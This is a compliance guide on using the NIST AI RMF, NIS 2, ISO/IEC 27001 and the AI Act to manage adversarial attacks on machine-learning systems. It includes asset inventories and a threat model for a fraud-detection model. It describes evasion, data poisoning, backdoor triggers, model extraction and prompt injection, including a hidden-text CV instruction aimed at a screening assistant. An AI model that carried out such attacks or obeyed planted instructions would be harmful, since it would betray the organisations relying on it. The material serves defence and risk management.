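# Applying the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, NIS 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 to adversarial attacks and data poisoning

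## The attacks and the three frameworks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of the defences against them. Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data. Anyone who can influence that data, or choose the finished system's inputs, therefore has some influence over its outputs. Researchers found the first poisoning attacks in security software, in 2006 against programs that generate signatures for computer worms and in 2008 against spam filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024.

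Many of the organisations that face these attacks already manage security under a general framework. Three of the best known are the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), NIS 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, and is the only one of the three that is about AI. NIS 2 is a European Union directive on cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard against which an outside auditor can certify an organisation. The current editions all appeared between October 2022 and January 2023, when few organisations were using language models.

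### Training, models, inference and fine-tuning

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an email, into an output, such as the classification "spam". Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large language model has billions. Training sets these parameters. An algorithm runs the model on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In supervised learning, each example has a label that gives the right answer.

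Inference is using the finished model on new inputs. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a narrower job. A hospital might download a general image model and fine-tune it on its own X-rays. This saves money, but it also brings in whatever the original developer's training data contained.

Vassilev and colleagues divide AI systems into predictive ones, which classify things or estimate quantities, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. Predictive systems still made up most industrial applications when they wrote in March 2025, so the problem includes fraud detectors and camera systems as well as chatbots.

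### The attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at inference so that the trained model gives the wrong output. The model itself is unchanged. The altered input (an adversarial input, or in research papers an "adversarial example") often looks ordinary to a person. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can lead a car's vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A spammer, for example, might open hundreds of mailboxes and mark junk messages as "not spam" so that the filter lets them through after its next round of training. Some poisoning aims to make the model useless on all inputs, while targeted poisoning changes its answers only on a few chosen ones. Clean-label poisoning works through the content of the examples alone, so the attacker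 does not need control of the labels.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker usually plants it by poisoning the training data so that every example containing the trigger is paired with the answer the attacker wants, and the model learns the association. The model performs normally on inputs without the trigger, so a routine accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. For example, a malware scanner with a backdoor might mark any file as safe if it contains a particular string of characters.

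Model poisoning changes the model's parameters directly. It is most common in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, and in supply chains, where a supplier can deliver a model that already contains malicious code. For example, if twenty banks jointly train a fraud detector, one of them could send doctored updates that make the detector ignore transfers to certain accounts.

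In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and uses the answers to work out its design or parameters, or to build a copy. A rival lender could submit thousands of invented applications to a credit-scoring service and train its own model on the scores.

Privacy attacks extract information about the training data. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set, data reconstruction recovers the content of records, and property inference reveals facts about the dataset as a whole. Revealing membership alone can cause harm. If a clinic trained a model only on records of patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a named person's record was in the training set also learns that the person has HIV.

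Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it into the model's input box (direct prompt injection) or hide it in a web page, email or document that the model later reads (indirect prompt injection). The attack works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between the two. For example, a job applicant could put white text on the white background of a CV, telling the employer's screening assistant to rank that applicant first.

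### NIST's taxonomy

Different communities use different words for these attacks, so Vassilev and colleagues wrote a taxonomy to give machine-learning and security staff a common language. They classify an attack by the kind of system it targets, the stage of the system's life at which it happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The goals follow the usual divisions of computer security. An availability attack stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity attack makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy attack leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. Privacy here means what a traditional security taxonomy would call confidentiality, so it includes model extraction even when no personal data is at stake. For generative systems there is a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the developer's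 restrictions on harmful uses.

The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. Training data control lets the attacker insert or modify training samples. Model control gives the attacker control of the parameters, and source code control extends to the training software or the open-source libraries it depends on. With testing data control, the attacker can alter the inputs the model receives in use. With query access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of a cloud-hosted model can. The sixth, label limit, is a restriction rather than a capability, and marks attacks in which the attacker cannot choose the labels.

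Each attack also has an identifier, and some have several, because NIST may number the same technique separately for each goal it serves.

| Attack | Goals | What the attacker needs | NIST identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | Testing data control; query access for black-box versions | NISTAML.022, .025 |
| Data poisoning | Availability, integrity | Training data control | NISTAML.012, .013, .024 |
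| Backdoor | Integrity; also privacy in generative systems | Training and testing data control, or source code control | NISTAML.021, .023 |
| Model poisoning | Availability, integrity; also a supply chain attack | Model control | NISTAML.011, .026, .051 |
| Model extraction | Privacy | Query access | NISTAML.031 |
| Privacy attacks on training data | Privacy | Query access | NISTAML.032, .033, .034, .037, .038 |
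| Prompt injection | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | Query access, or control of material the model reads | NISTAML.015, .018 |

The index also includes energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014), which are availability attacks that require only query access. The attacker sends inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their capabilities. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, and in the strictest tests also knows which defences are in place. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as everyone else. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but justify white-box analysis,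 despite its strong assumptions, as a way to test a system against the worst case. The distinction also matters for access control, because an outsider who can read but not change a model's parameters can still use them to prepare a stronger evasion attack.

NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. It focuses on agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as browsing the web or running commands on a computer, and adds a separate index of attacks on them. The 2025 edition already had a short section on agents and an identifier for attacks that compromise connected resources (NISTAML.039). Agents deserve the extra attention because a successful prompt injection can make an agent with mailbox access send bad text to somebody, whereas a chatbot would only produce the text. Until NIST settles the draft, the 2025 identifiers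 are safer to use in a risk register. Recent NIST titles use the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use it for AI, though Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now.

### Misleading a model without breaching a system

In a conventional intrusion, the attacker steals a password or exploits a fault in a server's software, then reads or changes something the organisation had closed to outsiders. Each step crosses a boundary of the kind that passwords, firewalls, file permissions and intrusion alarms guard or watch. Afterwards, the security team can usually find the stolen account or unpatched server and secure it.

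An attacker can mislead a model without breaching a security boundary. Suppose an online lender uses a model to flag fraudulent applications. A fraudster submits forty applications through the public form, varying the stated occupation and loan size, notes which ones pass, and settles on a combination that the model scores as safe. The form accepts every application because each is in the permitted format. The fraudster has not altered any files or taken over any accounts, and the server log entries look like applications from forty customers. The lender can nevertheless no longer rely on the model to flag this fraudster's applications.

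Poisoning can be just as hard to notice. An attacker only has to publish text on the public web and wait for a developer's software to collect it for training, or submit feedback as a customer of a product that retrains on it.

Ordinary security still matters. NIST's list of attacker capabilities divides fairly well into those used to mislead a system and those that involve breaching one. Query access and testing data control need no break-in when a service is open to the public, and neither does training data control when the data comes from the web or from users. Model control and source code control normally require a break-in, a dishonest supplier or a dishonest partner in federated learning. Vassilev and colleagues note that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack, and they leave attacks on the underlying platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. An organisation with weak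 passwords should fix them first, but it should not expect strong passwords to stop the fraudster with forty applications.

Machine-learning models are also harder to repair than conventional software, in which a fault is often a few lines of code that can be patched. An evasion attack exploits the way the whole model has fitted its data, so there may be no single part to patch. Modern cryptography often relies on algorithms with formal proofs of security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no equivalent proofs, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on how well common defences can work. People therefore adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may show that they do not. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems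 to AI, in support of a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems. If that is right, a single test before launch cannot settle whether a model is secure.

### What "risk-based" means

Under a risk-based framework, an organisation has to establish what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do, and then focus on the greatest risks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Some other security requirements are the same for everybody, such as a rule that every laptop must have an encrypted disk.

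*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) traces the idea to two traditions. In the legal tradition, regulators concentrate on the most dangerous activities and lighten the load on the rest. In the managerial tradition, which comes from management and engineering, the standard ISO 31000 supplied a general vocabulary that later standards adapted. The two traditions can give different answers. Under the EU's AI Act, a separate law from NIS 2, a system's risk tier depends mainly on whether its intended purpose appears on a predefined list, and critics object that such a list may misjudge the danger. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 27001 belong to the managerial tradition. NIS 2 mixes the two, since lists of sectors largely determine which organisations must comply, while an organisation's own exposure determines how much it must do.

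A risk-based framework can cover attacks that its drafters never considered, because it applies to risks rather than named techniques. Once a lender has written "applicants can probe and evade the fraud model" in its risk register, all three frameworks give it a reason to act, but nothing happens until somebody writes that entry. Neither the ten measures of NIS 2 nor the control list of ISO/IEC 27001 mentions evasion or data poisoning, so a security team that has not heard of these attacks will not learn of them there. NIST's taxonomy is useful alongside the frameworks because it names them. Vassilev and colleagues decline to advise in it on how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends too heavily on the use.

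### The AI RMF

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to produce the AI RMF. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview, the work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the framework's purpose is to help organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems manage the risks and promote trustworthy use. It is voluntary and applies to any sector.

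The working part of the framework is the Core, which consists of four functions divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) they run as follows:

- Govern (6 categories, 19 subcategories) concerns the organisation as a whole: policies, responsibilities, training, an inventory of AI systems, and arrangements for software and data from third parties.
- Map (5 categories, 18 subcategories) establishes the context of a particular system, including its purpose, its components, the organisation's tolerance for risk, and the likelihood and size of each possible impact.
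- Measure (4 categories, 22 subcategories) covers testing before release, monitoring in use, and the tracking of risks over time.
- Manage (4 categories, 13 subcategories) covers decisions and responses: which risks to treat first, how to switch off a system that misbehaves, how to recover from an incident and whom to tell.

Each subcategory describes an outcome and leaves the method open. Measure 2.7, the only one of the 72 that mentions security by name, calls for the organisation to evaluate and document the security and resilience of its AI system, but prescribes no test or pass mark. NIST adds that the Core is not a checklist, that an organisation may select the subcategories it has the capacity for, and that most users would start with Govern, then Map, then Measure or Manage. This flexibility suits a small organisation, but it also means that a statement such as "we follow the AI RMF"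 is weak evidence that anyone has tried to evade the model.

Companion documents add some detail to the AI RMF. The Playbook suggests actions for the subcategories, and the Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers twelve areas of risk and, according to Dhiman, suggests more than two hundred actions. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also lists a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure, which would make the AI RMF more relevant to the kinds of operator that NIS 2 regulates.

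NIST had not replaced version 1.0 of its framework by early December 2026, though it describes a revised version as in progress. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The parts most likely to change are therefore Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and Map 1.2, on the make-up of the teams that establish context. The instructions do not cover the subcategories on security, third parties and incidents, so work done against version 1.0 will probably carry over unless NIST changes more than the plan required.

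### NIS 2

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted Directive (EU) 2022/2555, known as NIS 2, on 14 December 2022. It replaced a 2016 directive that member states had applied unevenly, and is meant to achieve a high common level of cybersecurity across the Union. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law. It places obligations on organisations in listed sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure.

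Article 21 contains the security duties. Its first paragraph requires measures that are appropriate and proportionate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art, the cost, the organisation's size and exposure, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. The second paragraph sets a minimum of ten measures:

- (a) policies on risk analysis and the security of information systems
- (b) incident handling
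- (c) business continuity, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management
- (d) supply chain security, including relations with direct suppliers and service providers
- (e) security in the acquisition, development and maintenance of systems, including the handling and disclosure of vulnerabilities
- (f) procedures for assessing whether the security measures work
- (g) basic cyber hygiene and training
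- (h) policies on cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption
- (i) security of human resources, access control and asset management
- (j) where appropriate, multi-factor or continuous authentication, and secured communications, including for emergencies

Several of these measures, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, guard against unauthorised access and would not have hindered the fraudster with forty applications. Others, above all risk analysis, secure development and the assessment of effectiveness, are broad enough to cover attacks that mislead a model. The directive also defines an incident broadly, as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that a system provides. A model that an attacker has steered into wrong decisions can fit that definition without any intrusion, although the directive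 gives no example that would settle the point.

### ISO/IEC 27001

A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote ISO/IEC 27001, which grew out of BS 7799, a British standard of the 1990s. The first international edition appeared in 2005, the second in 2013 and the current one in October 2022. The standard specifies an information security management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, processes and reviews an organisation uses to keep its information secure. Auditors certify that system, not individual products or models.

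The binding requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires the organisation to define its context and the scope of the system, and clause 5 makes senior management responsible for it. Clause 6 covers planning, including risk assessment and treatment. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and documentation, and clause 8 covers putting the plans into operation. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audit and management review, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct failures and keep improving. Together they form the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, has the same clause structure, so an organisation with a system for one standard can extend it to cover the other.

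Annex A is a reference list of 93 controls: 37 organisational, 8 concerning people, 14 physical and 34 technological. They range from threat intelligence and supplier agreements to locked rooms, secure coding and network monitoring. Under clause 6, an organisation first determines which controls it needs to treat its risks, drawing on any source, and then compares them with Annex A to make sure it has not overlooked a necessary one. It does not have to adopt every control in the annex, but its Statement of Applicability must list the chosen controls and justify each inclusion and each exclusion from the annex. A bank may therefore write its own control, such as "test the fraud model against adversarial inputs before every release", and an auditor can hold the bank to it like any other.

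Whether the bank gets that far depends on how it reads Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 27001, which ties risk assessment to the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An evasion attack leaves the stored data and the model file intact but makes the model's verdict wrong. An assessor who takes integrity to mean only that nobody has tampered with the bank's records will therefore find no loss to assess. If the assessor counts the model's verdicts as information the bank relies on, the wrong verdict is a serious loss, and the rest of the standard applies to it as usual.

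## Deciding which rules apply and listing what needs protection

The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 27001 are voluntary, but an organisation must comply with any law that covers it. It therefore makes sense to check whether NIS 2 applies, then the EU's AI Act, before deciding whether an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is worth having. To assess its risks, the organisation also needs an inventory of the datasets, models and accounts an attacker could use.

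### Whether NIS 2 applies

NIS 2 applies to organisations based on their sector and size, not on whether they use AI. Annex I of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022) lists eleven sectors of high criticality: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, business-to-business IT services, public administration and space. Annex II adds seven more, including food, chemicals, postal services and some manufacturing.

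Within these sectors, the directive generally applies to medium-sized and larger organisations. It uses the size classes in a 2003 EU recommendation, under which an organisation is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet total both exceed €10 million. It also covers some organisations of any size, such as telecoms providers, domain name registries and the sole provider of an essential service in a country.

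The NIS 2 annexes list specific types of organisation, so being in a covered sector does not by itself bring an organisation under the directive. The online lender with the fraud model, for example, is probably outside NIS 2 if it funds its loans from investors, because Annex I covers "credit institutions", which take deposits from the public. Banks are listed, but Article 4 gives precedence to sector laws that are at least as strict, and for banks the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaces most of the NIS 2 requirements. AI developers are not listed, but a company that rents out access to its model might still count as a cloud computing provider, depending on how it delivers the service.

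Every organisation in scope of NIS 2 is either "essential" or "important". Article 21 sets the same security duties for both, but supervision and penalties differ.

| | Essential | Important |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Annex I organisations above the medium-sized ceiling (250 or more staff, or turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million), plus some others | Everyone else in scope |
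| Supervision | Inspections, random checks and regular audits, with or without suspicion | Action after evidence or an indication of a breach |
| Ceiling for fines | At least €10 million or 2% of the group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | At least €7 million or 1.4%, whichever is higher |
| Temporary ban on a chief executive | Possible if other orders fail | Not in the directive |

A hospital with 300 staff is therefore essential, and a clinic with 120 is important. A food manufacturer with 2,000 staff is normally only important, because food is in Annex II. In both classes, the percentage limit on fines exceeds the fixed limit once turnover passes €500 million. An essential company in a group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €40 million. National law may set a higher limit.

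Under Article 20 of NIS 2, the management body must approve the organisation's security measures, oversee them and take training, and national law must allow that body to be held liable for breaches of Article 21. Security teams therefore have a good reason to report the risks to models to the board. If a utility schedules its power supply with a forecasting model and its board approves a security plan that never mentions the model, the board will find it hard to argue later that it wasn't responsible for the model.

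### Organisations outside the EU

NIS 2 can apply to a company with no office in the EU. Under Article 26, such a company must appoint a representative in the EU if it offers certain digital services there. These include cloud and data centre services, managed services, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. If the company does not appoint one, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it.

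NIS 2 can also affect a company through its contracts. Article 21 requires the organisations it covers to manage the security of their supply chains, including each direct supplier's vulnerabilities and development practices. Suppose a German hospital pays a company in Nairobi to label X-rays. The labelling company has no duties under NIS 2, but the hospital has to consider what would happen if someone there changed the labels, and will probably write security terms into the contract. The duty extends only to direct suppliers, so the hospital could overlook a subcontractor of the labelling company unless the contract covers it.

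### National laws and the proposed amendments

NIS 2 is a directive, so it binds companies only through national law. Only four member states passed theirs by the October 2024 deadline, according to ECSO's *NIS2 Directive Transposition Tracker* (2025), and the European Commission opened infringement procedures against the other 23 that November. It sent formal warnings to 19 of them in May 2025, according to Goodwin's *Navigating NIS2* (2025). By March 2026, Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026) listed only France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain as still to transpose the directive. Luxembourg's law took effect on 10 May, leaving four by that count. Organisations in those four countries should check the current position with their national authority.

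National laws also differ, because NIS 2 sets a minimum and lets countries go further. Deloitte's *Navigating NIS2 Compliance* (2026) reports that Croatia, Czechia and Poland have widened the list of sectors, while Belgium kept the list but wrote its own framework of controls. An organisation outside the directive's annexes may therefore still be covered by a national law. The Commission set more detailed requirements for many digital providers in a regulation of October 2024. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published non-binding guidance on these requirements, including on asset management and supply chain security.

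The rules may soon change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated January, would amend NIS 2 in several ways that affect who is bound and how:

- "Small mid-caps" would normally be important rather than essential. heise online's *Cybersecurity* gives the limits as fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The hospital with 300 staff would probably qualify.
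- Organisations could use certificates from new European schemes to help show that they comply, according to the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*. The Commission would also issue guidelines to stop organisations from passing undue obligations on to suppliers outside the directive's scope.
- The duty to appoint a representative would extend to all essential and important entities that offer services in the EU without being established there, according to Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package*.

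The proposal is not yet law. It was at first reading in Parliament on 9 June, the date of the last activity recorded in BILL's legislative tracker, *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026). If it passes, member states will have a year to put it into national law, according to the National Law Review. An organisation currently classed as essential should plan on the basis that it still is.

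A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would change how organisations report incidents but not the scope of NIS 2. It would create a single reporting point for NIS 2, DORA, data protection law and other laws, which Chambers expects to start 18 months after adoption. Member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with Parliament.

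### Whether the AI Act names the attack

A supervisor can read NIS 2's general wording as covering a poisoned model, but the organisation has to make that connection itself. Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly covers such attacks, requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but its phrase about inputs designed to make a model err probably covers it.

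NIS 2 applies to an organisation and all the systems it uses to provide its services, whereas Article 15 applies to a single AI system, and the provider that develops it and puts it on the market has to do most of the work. The AI Act covers providers from any country that place systems on the EU market, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may therefore have to protect it under NIS 2, while Article 15 requires the manufacturer to build it to withstand attack.

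An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. Annex I lists product laws, and a system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, such as a lift, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Annex III exempts systems used to detect financial fraud, so the online lender's credit-scoring model is high-risk but its fraud model is not, even though fraudsters have a stronger motive to attack the fraud model.

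Article 15 does not apply yet. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July, partly because the technical standards were late. (This is a different law from the Digital Omnibus on data and incident reporting.) The dates are now:

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
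|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

Until then, NIS 2 gives the organisations it covers a stronger legal reason to act, despite its vaguer wording. After December 2027, a recruitment company well outside the scope of NIS 2 may have clearer duties on data poisoning than a power company. The Omnibus also restates that manufacturers can use compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, to show that a high-risk system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the system's declaration of conformity covers them.

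Organisations that want to prepare can already use a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity part of Article 15 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). The guide describes poisoning, evasion and extraction, along with attacks through suppliers and through physical traces such as power consumption. It warns readers not to treat its list as complete.

### Whether to certify, and what the certificate should cover

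Neither NIS 2 nor the AI Act requires an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Organisations usually want one because customers ask for it, or because it saves them from answering many security questionnaires. They can also follow the standard without paying for an audit. But if neither law obliges the online lender to protect its fraud model, a certification audit may be the only time an outsider looks at how the lender protects it.

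The auditor examines the model only if the organisation has included it in the scope, which is stated on the certificate. A narrow scope is legitimate, and it is cheaper and quicker to certify, but readers of a certificate often look at the logo and skip the scope statement.

Suppose the lender certifies "operation of the online loan platform", which covers the website, the production servers, the customer database and the staff who run them. The data scientists train the fraud model elsewhere, in their own cloud account, using past applications and labels from an outside review firm. Every Sunday a new model file arrives on the production server. The auditor checks who may log in to that server, whether the lender keeps backups and whether it approves new releases, and the lender passes. Nobody has asked who can edit the training data, how the review firm vets its staff or where the data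 scientists got the text model they built on. An attacker can poison the training data without entering the audited area, and the poisoned model still reaches the production server as an approved release.

As a partial safeguard, the standard requires an organisation setting its scope to consider the interfaces and dependencies between its own activities and those of others. A good auditor may therefore ask where the model file comes from, but the lender can answer that another team supplies it and show an internal agreement. It is safer to write the pipeline into the scope, for example as "development, training and operation of the models used in loan applications, including the collection and labelling of training data". The review firm would still be a separate company, but auditors could examine the lender's controls over it.

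A useful rule is to include in the scope every place where someone in the organisation can change what the model does. Customers can check whether a supplier has done this by asking for its scope statement and Statement of Applicability as well as its certificate.

### The AI asset inventory

Drawing that boundary requires an inventory, which all three frameworks call for in some form. NIS 2 does so through asset management, ISO/IEC 27001 through a control in Annex A, and the AI RMF through its Govern function. None of them sets out what to record about a model. AESIA's method is a good starting point because it begins with the assets and actors at each stage of the system's life and then links them. In practice, this means recording who or what can change each asset.

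The inventory should cover:

- **Datasets and their origin.** Record where each training, test and fine-tuning set came from, when, and which version each model used.
- **Labels.** Record who assigns them and by what rule. Labels often come from a different source than the data, and a person who can change only the labels can still poison a model.
- **Base models.** Record the publisher, version and download source of any model the organisation built on. A backdoor in the base model may survive fine-tuning.
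- **Weights.** These are the learned parameters of a finished model, usually stored as one or more files. Record where they are and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
- **Training code and pipelines.** Include the open-source libraries, and the automated jobs that collect data, retrain the model and release it.
- **Retrieval sources.** Many language-model systems look up documents before answering. List every mailbox, website and shared folder they read, since any of them could carry an indirect prompt injection.
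- **Service accounts.** These are the accounts that programs use to log in to other systems. Record what each can read, write and trigger.
- **Suppliers.** Include labelling firms, cloud hosts and publishers of free models, with whom there may be no contract.

An entry for the lender's fraud model might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and owner | Flags loan applications for manual review; head of fraud operations | Owner |
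| Dataset | 2.1 million applications since January 2023, from the public web form; version 2026-11 | Anyone who applies for a loan; two data engineers |
| Labels | "Genuine" after 90 days of repayments; disputed cases go to the review firm | Borrowers, by repaying; fraud team; review firm's staff |
| Base model | Open text model that processes job titles and employers' names; downloaded March 2025; training data unknown | Publisher, before download; data scientists, afterwards |
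| Weights | Version 4.2.31 in the model store; hash recorded; last 12 versions kept | Training account; two administrators |
| Code | Internal repository and 41 open-source libraries | Six data scientists; library maintainers |
| Pipeline | Retrains every Sunday; releases automatically if test accuracy holds | Platform team |
| Retrieval sources | None | – |
| Service accounts | Training account reads applications and writes weights; scoring account only reads weights | Platform team |
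| Suppliers | Cloud host; review firm; publisher of the base model (no contract) | – |

The right-hand column lists facts that perhaps no single member of staff has put together. Members of the public contribute to the training data, and a new model can go live without anyone looking at it. A fraudster could take out small loans and repay them for 90 days so that the pattern is labelled "genuine", then exploit it later. Anyone who takes over the training account can replace the model.

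A shared dataset or base model should have its own identifier, recorded in the entry for every model that uses it. If someone later finds a fault in the dataset or base model, the organisation can look up every model that used it.

Organisations that rent a model from a provider will be unable to fill in several fields, and these are worth marking "unknown". They can still list the provider, the model version, whether the provider can change that version without notice, and everything on their own side. For a customer-service assistant built on a rented language model, the important entries are likely to be the emails it reads and the accounts it can use.

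### When the inventory lists a model only as "software"

Many organisations already have an asset register and can easily add a model to it with a line such as "Fraud detection 4.2, in-house software, production server 7, owner: IT". That line is accurate, but it leads people to treat the model like any other program.

The risk assessor reads the entry and considers the usual software risks of outages, stolen passwords and missing patches. The entry doesn't show that loan applicants help to train the model. Nobody raises a change request for the Sunday retraining, because the lender's change control covers changes to code, and retraining changes the model's behaviour without changing the code. The supplier register lists the review firm under staffing services and omits the base model, because the model was free and never went through purchasing.

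The gap matters most after an attack. Suppose the lender discovers in November that a criminal group has been feeding it false applications since August. With only the software entry, the team cannot tell which versions of the model were trained on them, so it restores last week's backup of server 7, which contains a poisoned model. With the fuller entry, the team can find the last version trained before August, if the lender has kept it. The sample entry shows that it has not, because the store holds 12 versions, which go back less than three months at one retraining a week.

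## Estimating how likely and how costly an attack is

An inventory shows who could attack a model and through which asset. To decide which attacks to deal with first, an organisation has to estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. It can usually work out much of the harm from its own records. Likelihood is harder to estimate because nobody has good figures on how often attackers poison or evade models. The ranking of risks may therefore depend on a guess.

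### What the three frameworks require

Under clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation defines its risk criteria, including how much risk it will accept, then identifies its risks and gives each one an owner. For each risk, it must assess the potential consequences and the "realistic likelihood", determine a level of risk, compare that level with its criteria and set priorities for treatment, according to High Table's *ISO 27001 Clause 6.1.2 Information Security Risk Assessment*. ISO/IEC 27005, ISO's guidance titled *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, covers the same steps in more detail.

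The clause also requires repeated assessments to "produce consistent, valid and comparable results" (quoted in IT Governance's *ISO 27001 Risk Assessments*). This is difficult for attacks on AI. One assessor may rate poisoning "unlikely" because it has never happened to the company, while another rates it "likely" because researchers find it easy. It helps to define each rating as a frequency, such as "at least once in five years" for "likely", and to record the evidence for every estimate.

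The AI RMF places this work in subcategory 5.1 of the Map function. Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Map* lists evidence an organisation can use, including the system's expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the development team. NIST counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment as well as harm to organisations. The draft of version 2.0, which NIST (2026) released for comment on 9 December 2026 under the name SI Risk Management Framework, keeps Map as one of the four functions.

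Article 21 of NIS 2 requires an all-hazards approach, so the analysis must cover accidents and natural events as well as attacks. A fraud model can lose accuracy because a criminal changed the training labels, an employee mislabelled a batch, or a flood destroyed the newest data. The organisation must also consider societal and economic impact when it judges how severe an incident would be.

None of the three frameworks gives a probability for any attack or prescribes a formula, so the organisation has to make its own estimate. A sensible place to start is with the people who might carry out the attack.

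### A threat model for one system

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they would gain. For example, a hypothetical mobile-money operator lets customers hold and send money through accounts on their phones, and local shopkeepers act as agents who exchange that money for cash. The operator handles 2 million transfers a month, of which 0.2% are fraudulent. A model scores every transfer and blocks those it classifies as fraud. Once a month the operator retrains the model on the past year's transfers, with labels from customers' complaints and its own investigators.

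| Who | Influence on the training data | Access to the model | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Their transfers become training examples, and their complaints affect the labels | Can see which transfers go through | Their fraudulent transfers pass |
| Agents | Can send many transfers through accounts they control | As for customers, but at higher volume | A share of the fraud |
| Investigators | Decide the labels in disputed cases | Can see the scores | Bribes from fraudsters |
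| Data scientists | Can change data, labels and code | Can copy or replace the model | Bribes, or revenge after a dispute |
| Cloud host's staff | Could alter stored files | Could copy the model | Bribes from fraudsters |
| Outsiders | None until they open an account | None until they open an account | As for customers, once they have an account |

Customers can reach the model most easily but have little influence over its training, since one person's transfers are a tiny share of the 24 million a year. A fraudulent customer would probably do better to probe the model and evade it. An investigator can do much more damage by mislabelling transfers. The operator sees only about 4,000 fraudulent transfers a month, so an investigator who marks 400 of them as genuine corrupts a tenth of that month's fraud examples.

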